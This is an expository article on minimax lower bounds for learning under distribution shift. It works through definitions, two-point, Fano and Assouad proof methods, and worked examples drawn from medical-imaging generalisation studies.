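# Minimax lower bounds for out-of-distribution generalisation

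## What does a minimax lower bound say about unseen test data?

A minimax lower bound for out-of-distribution generalisation is a theorem that no learning method can guarantee an error below a certain level on every problem in a given class, where the test data may follow a different distribution from the training data. The minimax criterion comes from statistical decision theory, which Abraham Wald set out in 1950. Most later results in statistics and machine learning assume that training and test data share one distribution, an assumption that out-of-distribution bounds drop.

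Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to recognise pneumonia on chest X-rays from American hospital systems. They measured each network's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random film with pneumonia above a random film without it. A network trained on pooled films from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital reached 0.931 on new films from the same two places, but only 0.815 on films from Indiana University's hospital network. Pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of films) than at the NIH (1.2%) or in Indiana (1.0%), and a second network could identify the hospital from the film alone more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking the pooled test films by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Part of the pooled network's high score may therefore have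 come from recognising the hospital, which does not help it detect pneumonia in the Indiana films.

The size of the drop is uncertain because Indiana contributed only 39 positive films, and networks trained on data from only one of the two hospitals showed no significant drop there. Still, all six models in a systematic review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, did somewhat worse on independent data, and *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports an average AUC loss of 0.12 on outside datasets. These measurements don't show whether another method would have avoided the loss. A minimax lower bound addresses that question, and stating one requires a few definitions.

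### Risk, shift sets and robust risk

A domain, or environment, is one data distribution among several, such as the X-ray films and diagnoses of one hospital. The training data come from the source distribution, and the predictor has to perform on the target distribution. Domain generalisation means learning from several domains to predict in a new one without any data from it. The pooled pneumonia network is an example with two source domains.

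The risk $R(f;Q)$ of a predictor $f$ on a distribution $Q$ is its expected loss on $Q$. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. AUC is not a risk in this sense, because it compares pairs of films. Excess risk is the risk of $f$ minus the risk of the best predictor allowed for comparison. If the best predictor errs on 8% of the target's films and $f$ errs on 11%, the excess risk of $f$ is 3 percentage points. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) defines generalisation error under shift as excess risk relative to the smallest loss possible on the target. The usual baseline is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses the predictor with the lowest average loss on the pooled training data.

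Nothing follows about Indiana until somebody specifies what Indiana might be like. The shift set $\mathcal{Q}$ does this: it contains every target distribution that the analysis allows. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, call it the robustness set. The robust risk of a fixed predictor is its largest risk over the set:

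$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)=\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}} R(f;Q).$$

The symbol sup, for supremum, means the largest value, or the smallest upper bound if no largest value exists. A shift set can contain, for example, all distributions near the source, all mixtures of the training domains, or all results of certain causal interventions. A common restriction is covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes but the relation of label to input stays the same. This assumption can easily fail between hospitals. Where pneumonia is thirty times as common, the same ambiguous shadow may be much more likely to mean pneumonia.

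### The formula and the order of its quantifiers

A learner $A$ is any rule that turns a training sample $S$ into a predictor $A(S)$. The rule may use random numbers and unlimited computation, and its designer may know the shift set. A problem is a pair $(P,Q)$ of a source and a target, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the class of pairs under study, so the shift set enters through the targets that $\mathcal{C}$ allows for each source. With several training domains, $P$ stands for the whole list of them. The minimax excess risk with $n$ training examples is

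$$\mathfrak{M}_n(\mathcal{C})=\inf_{A}\ \sup_{(P,Q)\in\mathcal{C}}\ \mathbb{E}_{S\sim P^n}\Big[R(A(S);Q)-\inf_{f\in\mathcal{F}}R(f;Q)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of predictors allowed for comparison and inf, for infimum, is the counterpart of sup for smallest values. In words, from the inside outwards: take a learner and a problem, draw training data from the source, and average the learner's excess risk on the target over such draws. Find the problem in the class where this average is worst. Then choose the learner whose worst problem is least bad. Without the inner subtraction the same formula gives the minimax risk itself. A lower bound is an inequality $\mathfrak{M}_n(\mathcal{C})\ge\varepsilon$: for each learner, some problem in $\mathcal{C}$ brings its average excess risk up to $\varepsilon$, or as close to $\varepsilon$ as one likes.

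The learner comes first in the formula and the bad problem second, so the bad problem may depend on the learner. Suppose, for example, that a predictor sees only whether a film carries a certain printed marker, and that half of the films at the new hospital carry it. The shift set contains two possible new hospitals. At one, exactly the films with the marker show pneumonia, and at the other, exactly the films without it do. The training hospital prints no markers, so the training data are the same in either case. Each problem is easy on its own, because one fixed rule makes no errors there. But a rule that is right about a film at one hospital is wrong about the same film at the other, so its two error rates add up to 1 and the larger is at least 1/2. Calling every film positive gives an error rate of 1/2 at both hospitals, so the minimax risk is exactly 1/2.

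Reversing the order, so that the learner may depend on the problem, would give zero here. Krishnamurthy (2017), in *Lecture 21*, makes the general point that a learner that has to handle only one specified distribution can ignore the data and output the best function for that distribution. Taking the supremum rules this out, because each learner is then evaluated on its worst-case distribution.

The same dependence appears in a classical result without any shift. The result uses the VC dimension of a class of classifiers, which is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can split three points in all eight ways if the points are not in a row, but they cannot split any four points in all sixteen ways, so their VC dimension is 3. Sutherland (2024), in *Lower Bounds; No Free Lunch*, proves that if the number of examples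 is at most half the VC dimension, then for every learner that picks its predictor from the class there is a distribution on which its error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Some member of the class predicts that distribution perfectly. Sutherland stresses that the hard distribution depends on both the learner and the sample size. With more data, the learner may do well on that distribution, but a different one can then be hard.

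### Failed methods, weak guarantees and impossibility

It is easy to slide from "this network did badly in Indiana" to "nothing could have done well there". The first is an observation about one training procedure. Zech and colleagues' own data contain a reason not to generalise from it: when they subsampled the pooled films so that both training hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia, the resulting network's score in Indiana no longer differed significantly from its internal score. (Equal scores do not by themselves mean a better score in Indiana.)

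A proof that one method fails does not show that every method must fail. Kostin and colleagues study a linear model in which the target can shift in directions that never varied during training. They show that for large shifts of this kind, two established methods, pooled least squares and anchor regression (a causally motivated method that guards against shifts resembling those in training), generally have a higher worst-case risk than the best achievable. This result shows that there is room to improve on these methods, whereas a minimax lower bound limits how well any method can do.

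A guarantee is an upper bound, a proof that a method's risk will not exceed some number. A method with a guaranteed error rate of at most 40% may never actually exceed 10%. As Sutherland points out, someone who has only upper bounds cannot tell whether a learner will really fail or whether the proof was not good enough.

An argument that no method can succeed has to cover every learner, including those nobody has invented. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, give a simple argument of this kind about transferring diagnostic tools from research hospitals to rural clinics. If all the observed hospitals have identical distributions and the clinic differs markedly from them, the observed data offer little reason to expect success at the clinic, however many hospitals there are. Without assumptions that relate the populations, a useful absolute guarantee can be impossible. But this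 conclusion depends on the class of problems considered, and an assumption that links the hospitals to the clinic shrinks that class and can make a guarantee possible.

### Limits that more data can and cannot remove

The minimax risk can stay above zero because the training data are finite, or because even exact knowledge of the source distributions would not determine which predictor is best on the test distribution. Econometricians have separated these two causes since Tjalling Koopmans introduced the term "identification" in 1949, and *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (Manski, 2022) extends the separation to decision making. To isolate the second cause, we suppose that the learner knows the source distributions exactly, as though it had infinite training data.

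The identification limit is the error that such a learner still has to risk. It exists because different targets fit the same training distributions, as in the marker example, where the limit stays at 1/2 however many films the training hospital supplies. *Reweighting for Transfer Classification* (2026) gives a geometric version, in which two classification problems have identical source distributions but different target directions. Econometricians call a quantity partially identified when the training distributions narrow it to a set of values without fixing it.

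The sampling limit is the error due to finite training data, and it shrinks with more examples or domains. Krishnamurthy gives the example of estimating the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1. No estimator using $n$ observations can guarantee an expected squared error below $1/(16n)$, and this bound approaches zero as $n$ grows.

Let $\mathfrak{M}_\infty$ be the minimax value when the learner knows $P$. Such a learner could generate its own sample of size $n$, so $\mathfrak{M}_\infty\le\mathfrak{M}_n$ for every $n$. Manski uses the same reasoning to bound what any decision rule can achieve with a finite sample. Checking only whether a bound falls as $n$ grows, instead of considering a learner that knows $P$, can mislead. For a class with infinite VC dimension, Sutherland's bound of 1/8 applies at every sample size, even though source and target coincide and a learner that knew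 the distribution could pick a perfect predictor.

More data of the same kind lower the sampling limit, but in Manski's account an identification problem can be addressed only with stronger assumptions or a new kind of data. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) gives missing outcomes as a simple example, because a larger sample also contains more of them. In domain generalisation, "more data" can mean more examples or more domains. Another million films from Mount Sinai and the NIH would add examples but leave the number of training domains at two, and *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) proves a separate lower bound on the number of domains.

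Some shifts only reduce the effective sample size. Harding, Singh and Kandasamy (2026), in *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources*, estimate a population mean from sources whose mix of groups differs from the target's. They assume that the response within a group follows the same distribution everywhere, that the mixes are known, and that every group occurs in at least one source, so with enough data they can estimate the mean as accurately as they like. In their example, 25% of a state's adults are physically active, compared with 80% of an urban clinic's patients. By their formula, 1,000 measurements at the clinic have an effective sample size of about 346 for estimating the state's mean.

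### When a lower bound is tight

A lower bound can be valid but nearly useless, as zero is for any excess risk. Measuring how much of the real difficulty a lower bound captures requires an upper bound on the same minimax risk. Any single learner provides one, because the maximum risk of any estimator is an upper bound on the minimax risk, as Carnegie Mellon University's lecture notes *Minimax Theory* explain. The minimax risk then lies between the two bounds. A lower bound is tight if some learner's worst-case risk matches it, and that learner is minimax-optimal.

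An upper bound can match a lower bound more or less closely. In the normal-mean example, the sample average has expected squared error $1/n$, which is 16 times the lower bound of $1/(16n)$. Both are proportional to $1/n$, so they determine the minimax rate but not the constant. Other results match only up to logarithmic factors. According to Sutherland, ERM is rate-optimal in this looser sense for classes of finite VC dimension when there is no shift. That theorem does not automatically apply to a learner that trains on $P$ and is tested on $Q$.

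Harding and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds for the population mean that agree to leading order, including the constant. Their bounds for classification differ by a factor of $\sqrt{K/q_{\min}}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $K$ is the number of groups and $q_{\min}$ is the smallest group's share of the target. With ten equal groups, that factor is 10. They believe the gap is an artefact of their analysis, but without a sharper proof the true minimax risk could lie anywhere between the bounds.

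A minimax-optimal learner need not be useful. In the marker example, the learner that calls every film positive is exactly minimax-optimal, because no learner has a better worst-case guarantee over the class.

The two bounds must also concern the same class of problems and the same measure of error. Those in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (2026) need careful comparison because the upper bound holds with high probability for each source-target pair, while the lower bound concerns expected risk over classes of pairs. A lower bound for a broad class does not show that a method is optimal on a narrower one, where a different learner might guarantee less error.

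## How is such a bound proved?

A lower bound has to hold for every learner, and we can't check learners one at a time. The proof therefore uses a few problems from the class $\mathcal{C}$ that produce similar training data but require different predictions on the target. If a learner did well on all of them, we could tell from its predictor which problem had generated the data. If the data don't contain that information, no such learner exists. The marker example is the extreme case, in which two problems produce identical training data.

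### From a good learner to a test

Take problems $(P_1,Q_1),\dots,(P_M,Q_M)$ from the class and write $\mathcal{E}_j(f)$ for the excess risk of $f$ on the target $Q_j$. Suppose that no predictor has an excess risk below $s$ on two of these targets. Draw $j$ at random, draw $n$ examples from $P_j$ and train the learner. Then guess that the true problem is the one on whose target the predictor has the lowest excess risk. This guess can be wrong only if the excess risk on the true target is at least $s$, and by Markov's inequality the probability of that is at most the expected excess risk divided by $s$. Therefore

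$$\max_j\ \mathbb{E}_{S\sim P_j^n}\big[\mathcal{E}_j(A(S))\big]\ \ge\ s\cdot\big(\text{smallest error probability of any test that guesses } j \text{ from } S\big).$$

The left side is a maximum over problems, and the argument bounds it from below by bounding an average over them, since a maximum is at least as large as any average. *Two New Families of Local Asymptotically Minimax Lower Bounds in Parameter Estimation* (2024) gives the general form, in which the best achievable average loss under any prior distribution over problems is a lower bound on the minimax loss. The prover may therefore choose both the problems and their weights.

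Without shift, $P_j=Q_j$, and raising one of the two factors on the right tends to lower the other. If wrong predictions on some inputs add a lot to the risk, those inputs are common, so the training sample will contain many of them. Under shift, $s$ depends on the targets and the testing error depends on the sources. Two problems can then differ in a way that is nearly undetectable from the training sample but adds a lot to the risk at test time.

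With two problems, the smallest testing error is $\tfrac12(1-\mathrm{TV})$. The total variation distance TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. For two problems one can also skip the guess and average directly, which gains a factor of 2. If $\mathcal{E}_1(f)+\mathcal{E}_2(f)\ge\Delta$ for every predictor $f$, then

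$$\max_{j}\ \mathbb{E}_{S\sim P_j^n}\big[\mathcal{E}_j(A(S))\big]\ \ge\ \frac{\Delta}{2}\Big(1-\mathrm{TV}(P_1^n,P_2^n)\Big).$$

The two sample distributions share a total mass of $1-\mathrm{TV}$. On that shared mass, the learner outputs the same predictor whichever problem is true, so its excess risks on the two problems add up to at least $\Delta$. This is Lucien Le Cam's two-point method.

### One rare region and two possible labels

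Suppose films from one type of scanner make up a fraction $p$ of the source and a fraction $q$ of the target. The learner knows the correct label of every other film. In world 0 all films from this type of scanner have label 0, and in world 1 they all have label 1. Within each world, labels depend on inputs in the same way at source and target, so this is covariate shift. Each world has a perfect predictor, so excess risk equals the error rate.

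A sample of $n$ independent examples contains no film from this scanner with probability $(1-p)^n$. Given that this happens, the sample has the same distribution in both worlds, and so does the learner's predictor. Let $r$ be the expected share of the scanner's target films that the predictor then labels 1. Its expected error in this case is at least $qr$ in world 0 and at least $q(1-r)$ in world 1. For all other samples, count the error as zero, which can only favour the learner. The expected errors in the two worlds then satisfy

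$$\mathbb{E}_0[R]+\mathbb{E}_1[R]\ \ge\ (1-p)^n\,\big(qr+q(1-r)\big)=q(1-p)^n,$$

and since the larger of two numbers is at least half their sum,

$$\max\big(\mathbb{E}_0[R],\,\mathbb{E}_1[R]\big)\ \ge\ \frac q2\,(1-p)^n .$$

With $q=0.3$, $p=0.001$ and $n=1{,}000$, every learner has an expected error of at least 5.5% in one of the two worlds. With 10,000 examples, the bound falls to 0.0007%. If $p=0$, the bound stays at 15% for every $n$, which makes it an identification limit. The bound is tight for this pair of worlds because a learner that copies the scanner's label once it has seen it, and flips a fair coin otherwise, has an expected error of exactly $\tfrac q2(1-p)^n$ in both worlds.

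Without shift, $q$ equals $p$, and the same numbers give a bound of only 0.018%. No other value of $p$ would raise it much, because $p(1-p)^n$ never exceeds roughly $1/(en)$. A region rare enough for a sample to miss is too rare to cause much error on the same distribution. In the example, shift makes the region 300 times as common and raises the bound by the same factor.

The result also depends on which values of $p$ the class allows. If it contains every $p>0$, then for any $n$ some problem in the class has a bound arbitrarily close to $q/2$. Yet a learner that knew the source distribution exactly would know the scanner's label in all of these problems. Useful results on covariate shift therefore need a limit on how much more common an input can be in the target than in the source.

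### The same region with noisy labels

In the example above, a single film from the scanner is enough to identify the true world, so the bound falls exponentially with $n$. Noisy labels are harder to learn from. Suppose a film from the scanner has label 1 with probability $\tfrac12+\delta$ in one world and $\tfrac12-\delta$ in the other. The best predictor labels these films 1 in the first world and 0 in the second. The wrong choice raises the error probability on such a film from $\tfrac12-\delta$ to $\tfrac12+\delta$. A predictor that labels a share $r$ of these films 1 has excess risks of $2\delta q(1-r)$ and $2\delta q r$ in the two worlds. These add up to $\Delta=2\delta q$, so the two-point inequality gives a bound of $\delta q(1-\mathrm{TV})$.

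The total variation distance between two samples of size $n$ is awkward to compute directly. Provers usually go through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the expected logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that two distributions give to the data. It adds up over independent examples, and Pinsker's inequality states that $\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. Here only films from the scanner carry any information about the world. The sample contains $np$ of them on average, and for small $\delta$ each contributes about $8\delta^2$. Hence $\mathrm{KL}\approx 8np\delta^2$, TV is at most about $2\delta\sqrt{np}$, and

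$$\max_{\text{worlds}}\ \mathbb{E}[\text{excess risk}]\ \gtrsim\ q\,\delta\,\big(1-2\delta\sqrt{np}\big).$$

A larger $\delta$ makes mistakes more expensive but also makes the worlds easier to tell apart. The right side is largest at $\delta=1/(4\sqrt{np})$, where TV is at most about one half and the bound becomes

$$\frac{q}{8\sqrt{np}} .$$

*Geometry, Computation, and Optimality in Stochastic Optimization* (2019) describes the same choice as a general strategy, which is to take the largest separation that keeps the testing error at a positive constant.

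For $q=0.3$, $p=0.01$ and $n=10{,}000$, the training data contain about 100 films from the scanner and $\delta$ is 0.025. The expected number of positive labels among 100 films is 52.5 in one world and 47.5 in the other, with a standard deviation of 5, so the count is weak evidence of which world produced the data. The lower bound on excess error is 0.375 percentage points. With noise-free labels and the same $q$, $p$ and $n$, the bound would be below $10^{-40}$.

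This limit comes from sampling, and four times as many examples halve it. The bound does not imply that the error on any fixed problem falls as slowly as $1/\sqrt n$, because $\delta$ shrinks as $n$ grows. For a fixed $\delta$, the probability that a majority vote among the scanner's labels picks the wrong answer falls exponentially as $n$ grows.

### An application to calm and crisis regimes

*Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (Poudel, 2026) applies the two-point method to an environment that switches at random between a calm and a crisis regime. The learner trains only on calm data, and a crisis follows with probability $p_{01}$. A fraction $2\rho$ of crisis inputs are of a type that never occurs in calm periods, and two possible worlds give this type opposite labels. This type has source mass 0 and target mass $q=2\rho p_{01}$, so the rare-region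 bound with $p=0$ gives a lower bound of $q/2=\rho p_{01}$ for every sample size.

That argument holds, but the bound stated in the theorem is twice what the argument proves. Poudel states the bound as $p_{01}$ times half of a divergence between the regimes and sets that half equal to $\rho$, but by the preprint's own definition it equals $2\rho$ in this construction. If a crisis has a 5% probability and a fifth of crisis inputs are new, the proof gives a minimum error of 0.5%, whereas the stated formula gives 1%.

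For training data that include some crises, Poudel sketches a lower bound of order $1/\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}$, where $n_{\text{eff}}$ is a sample size reduced to account for dependence between successive observations. That reduction is appropriate for an upper bound, but a lower bound must hold even for a learner that uses all the information in the $n$ examples, so the sketch supports only the smaller order $1/\sqrt n$. If the labels are independent given the inputs, the noisy-region formula gives this order directly with $p=2\rho\pi$, where $\pi$ is the crisis share of the training data.

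The preprint also reports an empirical test on ten stock indices. A penalty computed from the later share of crisis days has a rank correlation of 0.73 with the size of the change in risk. A penalty computed from training data alone has a correlation of 0.08, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The higher figure is weak evidence for the theory, because the later crisis share is used to calculate both the penalty and the change in risk.

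### Fano's inequality for many alternatives

Two problems are often too few to capture the difficulty of a class. Suppose we estimate the mean of a normal distribution from $n$ samples, where the distribution has $d$ independent coordinates, each with variance $\sigma^2$. Two candidate means differ along a single line, so a two-point bound on the squared error is of order $\sigma^2/n$, although the minimax value is $d\sigma^2/n$. *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (Chen, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar gap for linear bandits, in which a learner repeatedly chooses an action and receives a noisy reward that depends linearly on it. Finding an action within $\varepsilon$ of the best takes on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, but a bound of the two-point type gives only $d/\varepsilon^2$.

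Fano's inequality, which comes from information theory, handles many alternatives at once. If $M$ problems are equally likely, any test that guesses the problem from the sample $S$ errs with probability at least

$$1-\frac{I(J;S)+\ln 2}{\ln M},$$

where $J$ is the index of the true problem and the mutual information $I(J;S)$ measures how much the sample reveals about it. This information is never more than the largest KL divergence $\kappa$ between any two of the $M$ sample distributions. Together with the reduction to testing, this gives a minimax excess risk of at least $s\,\big(1-(\kappa+\ln 2)/\ln M\big)$.

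With 1,024 problems and $\kappa=2$, every test is wrong at least 61% of the time. For two problems with a KL divergence of 2, Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound, and Fano's inequality never gives a positive one when $M=2$. Fano's method is useful when the number of conflicting problems grows quickly. In $d$ dimensions, a ball of radius 1 contains at least $2^d$ points that are at least ½ apart. So $\ln M$ is at least $d\ln 2$, and the KL divergence can grow in proportion to $d$ before the test becomes reliable. This gives the factor of $d$ missing from the two-point bound.

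In estimation problems, the targets conflict because of the distance between them. If two parameters are $2s$ apart, no estimate can be closer than $s$ to both. *High-probability minimax lower bounds* (2024) states Le Cam's, Fano's and Assouad's results in this form, for losses that depend on such a distance.

### Assouad's lemma for many binary choices

In 1983, Patrice Assouad extended the two-point idea to problems made up of many separate yes-or-no questions. Chen and colleagues picture his problems as the corners of a hypercube, where moving along an edge changes one answer. According to *Minimax Optimal Procedures for Locally Private Estimation* (2016), the method turns one estimation problem into multiple binary tests.

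The noisy scanner example extends easily. Replace the single scanner by $K$ types, each with source mass $p/K$ and target mass $q/K$, and let each type independently favour label 1 or label 0. This makes $2^K$ problems, and the excess risk is a sum over types. For any one type, pair up the problems that agree on all the others. Each pair is a two-point problem like the one above, so this type contributes on average at least about $(q/K)\big/\big(8\sqrt{np/K}\big)$. Summing over the $K$ types gives

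$$\frac q8\sqrt{\frac{K}{np}} .$$

With $K=25$ and the earlier values of $q$, $p$ and $n$, the bound rises from 0.4 to about 1.9 percentage points. The training data still contain about 100 relevant films, but only four for each question.

Setting $p=q=1$ removes the shift and leaves $\tfrac18\sqrt{K/n}$. Every labelling of the $K$ types is possible, so $K$ plays the role of the VC dimension. The result has the same order as the bound Sutherland quotes for classification without a perfect predictor.

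Sutherland also proves a noise-free bound that shows where shift enters. Let $v$ be the VC dimension. The source puts most of its mass on one common point and spreads a total of $(v-1)/(4n)$ over $v-1$ rare ones. With a probability above 7%, the sample contains at most half of the rare points. The learner can then only guess the labels of the others, so Sutherland's earlier bound of 1/8 applies to the error rate on the rare points. Multiplying by the mass of these points gives a total error of $(v-1)/(32n)$, or 0.3% for $v=101$ and $n=1{,}000$. If the target consists only of the rare points, their mass under the target is 1, so the same proof gives 12.5%. In both cases, the error is guaranteed to reach this level with a probability above 1%.

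Assouad's lemma suits losses that are at least as large as a sum over binary choices, and it needs only neighbouring problems to be hard to tell apart. A lower bound on the number of training domains also uses many binary choices. Fano's inequality doesn't need such a loss, but the form given here needs all $M$ problems to be hard to tell apart. Chen and colleagues derive both methods and Le Cam's as special cases of one framework, which also covers learners that choose which data to collect.

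### Shifts that move every observation

In the scanner examples, shift changes how often certain inputs occur. A difference in imaging technique between hospitals may instead alter every film slightly. *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift* (Chao and Dobriban, 2023) studies such shifts with the Wasserstein-2 distance, the smallest root-mean-square distance that observations must move to turn one distribution into another. The learner sees data from a source distribution $\nu$ within distance $\varepsilon$ of a clean target distribution $\mu$ and has to estimate a parameter of $\mu$.

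They extend the reduction to testing, and with it all three methods, to arbitrary shift sets. The two-point version for squared error takes clean distributions $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ whose parameters are at least $2s$ apart, together with shifted versions $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ that the shift set allows. The minimax risk is then at least

$$\frac{s^2}{2}\Big(1-\mathrm{TV}(\nu_1^n,\nu_2^n)\Big).$$

The separation $s$ refers to the clean distributions and TV to the observed ones, so the prover can use the allowed shift to bring the observed distributions closer together. For a normal mean with variance $\sigma^2$, suppose the clean means are 0 and $2s$ and each is moved by $\varepsilon$ towards the other. The observed means then differ by only $2(s-\varepsilon)$. With $s=\varepsilon+\sigma/(2\sqrt n)$, Pinsker's inequality keeps TV at or below one half, and the bound is $\tfrac14\big(\varepsilon+\sigma/(2\sqrt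 n)\big)^2$. As $n$ grows, the sampling term vanishes and the bound approaches $\varepsilon^2/4$.

Moving both clean distributions to the same $\nu$ isolates the identification limit, because TV is then zero for every $n$. Chao and Dobriban call the largest parameter distance for which this is possible the midpoint modulus of continuity. The ordinary modulus is the largest parameter distance between two clean distributions within $\varepsilon$ of each other. Normal distributions with means 0 and $2\varepsilon$ can both be shifted to mean $\varepsilon$, so the midpoint modulus is at least $2\varepsilon$ and no estimator can guarantee a squared error below $\varepsilon^2/2$.

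The exact minimax risk for this problem is also known. When all observations shift by the same constant, it equals $\varepsilon^2+\sigma^2/n$. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\sigma=1$, that is 0.02 at 100 observations and 0.0101 at 10,000, so beyond 100 observations most of the error comes from the shift. The sample mean attains the minimax risk in this case, and also when each observation may shift separately or an adversary coordinates the shifts across the whole sample. Chao and Dobriban find the exact constants in these two harder cases by averaging over a continuum of problems, using a normal prior on the mean and letting the prior's variance grow without limit.

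The modulus of continuity does not always give the right rate. Suppose the clean data are uniform on an interval of length 1 and the task is to estimate its centre. Without shift, the midpoint between the smallest and largest observations has an expected squared error of about $1/(2n^2)$, much lower than the sample mean's $1/(12n)$, because the sharp ends of the interval are very informative. If the prover only slides the interval by up to $\varepsilon$, the ends stay sharp, and the two-point bound is of order $\varepsilon^2+1/n^2$.

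A more damaging shift smooths the ends over a width $\tau$. This moves only a fraction of about $\tau$ of the observations, each by about $\tau$, so the squared Wasserstein-2 distance is of order $\tau^3$. A Wasserstein-2 distance of $\varepsilon$ therefore allows a width of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. The Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data distribution changes when the centre moves slightly, falls to $\pi/\tau$ per observation. By the Cramér–Rao inequality, an unbiased estimator then has a variance of at least $\tau/(\pi n)$. The best estimator for the smoothed family is unbiased, and Chao and Dobriban obtain a minimax risk of at least $0.614\,\varepsilon^{2/3}/n$. For $n=10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.0001$ this is about $1.3\times10^{-7}$, some 34 times their two-point bound.

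They attribute the shortfall to Le Cam's method and the modulus of continuity, but they prove only that two-point constructions cannot improve on the modulus rate if the shifted distributions stay inside the original family. Blurred intervals are outside that family, and comparing two of them whose centres are $\sqrt{\tau/(\pi n)}$ apart recovers the rate $\varepsilon^{2/3}/n$, with a constant 16 times smaller than the one from Cramér–Rao. The difficulty therefore lies in finding the right shifted distributions.

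Even the improved bound may be far from tight. At the same values of $n$ and $\varepsilon$, the best upper bound that Chao and Dobriban prove is about $8.3\times10^{-6}$, roughly 63 times the improved lower bound. They conjecture that averaging two less extreme observations, one from each end of the sorted sample, could achieve an error of order $\varepsilon^{4/3}$ in this range.

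## How does the set of allowed shifts change the limit?

Enlarging the shift set can only raise the minimax risk. If every problem in a class $\mathcal{C}$ also belongs to a class $\mathcal{C}'$, then any learner's worst case over $\mathcal{C}'$ is at least as bad as its worst case over $\mathcal{C}$. Since this holds for every learner, it also holds for the best one:

$$\mathcal{C}\subseteq\mathcal{C}'\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\mathfrak{M}_n(\mathcal{C})\le\mathfrak{M}_n(\mathcal{C}').$$

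A lower bound for $\mathcal{C}$ therefore also holds for every class that contains $\mathcal{C}$, and a guarantee for $\mathcal{C}'$ also holds for every class contained in $\mathcal{C}'$. The proofs in the previous section relied on this when they used only a few problems from a class.

Tu, Zhang and Tao (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, bound the risk under an adversary who sees the predictor and can then move each test input by at most $\varepsilon$. Every distribution the adversary can produce lies within Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon$ of the original, so a bound on the risk over the whole Wasserstein ball also covers the adversary. This guarantee can be much weaker than necessary because the distance they use limits only the average movement. If every input lies 1 unit from the decision boundary and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the adversary cannot cause any errors.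 But the ball also contains distributions in which a tenth of the inputs have moved across the boundary and the rest have stayed put, so the worst-case error rate over the ball is about 10%.

The rule applies only if the larger class contains every problem in the smaller one and the measure of error stays the same. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, study an adversary who may replace each test input $x$ with any member of a set $\mathcal{U}(x)$. They include only problems that some allowed predictor solves perfectly despite the adversary. If $\mathcal{U}(x)$ contains every possible input, all examples in such a problem must have the same label, and one training example reveals it. Learning becomes easier under this stronger adversary because the class excludes almost every problem it had before.

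### Assumptions that do not suffice

When there are two labels and the target is unrestricted, the minimax error rate is 1/2, as in the marker example, because every target has a counterpart with all labels reversed. Source data then don't help in the worst case.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines whether three assumptions lower this limit: covariate shift, a small distance between the input distributions, and the existence of one predictor that does well on both source and target. In domain adaptation, the learner receives labelled examples from the source and unlabelled inputs from the target. A domain-generalisation learner lacks the target inputs, so the paper's negative results also apply to it.

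The last two come from a positive result by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the class from which the learner picks its predictor. The joint error is

$$\lambda=\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\big[R(f;P)+R(f;Q)\big],$$

the smallest total error that a single predictor can have on source and target. Let $d$ be the largest difference between the source and target probabilities that two members of $\mathcal{F}$ disagree (half of the divergence that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues define). Then every $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$ satisfies

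$$R(f;Q)\le R(f;P)+d+\lambda.$$

The proof compares $f$ with the predictor $f^*$ that attains $\lambda$. Where $f$ is wrong on the target, either $f^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree. The probability of disagreement on the target exceeds that on the source by at most $d$. On the source, the two can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which has probability at most $R(f;P)+R(f^*;P)$. Adding these terms gives the bound.

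With plenty of source data, ERM has a source error of at most about $\lambda$, so its target error is at most about $2\lambda+d$. For $\lambda=2\%$ and $d=3\%$, this bound is 7%. The guarantee does not require covariate shift. The learner can estimate $d$ from unlabelled inputs if $\mathcal{F}$ has finite VC dimension, but $\lambda$ depends on the target's labels, so without them we have to assume that $\lambda$ is small.

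Ben-David, Luu and colleagues proved that covariate shift cannot replace either of these two conditions. Their examples use threshold predictors on the interval from 0 to 1, which assign label 1 below some cutoff and label 0 above it. The example without a small $\lambda$ uses 2,000 evenly spaced points on the interval. The source is uniform over the odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and the target is uniform over the even-numbered ones. Two thresholds disagree on an interval, and every interval contains almost equal numbers of odd and even points, so $d$ is 0.001. The target's labels are either all 0 or all 1, and $\lambda$ is close to 1 if they are all 1. Covariate shift holds in both cases because no input occurs in both distributions. The learner also gets the same data in both cases, so its two expected error rates add up to 1 and one of them is at least 1/2.

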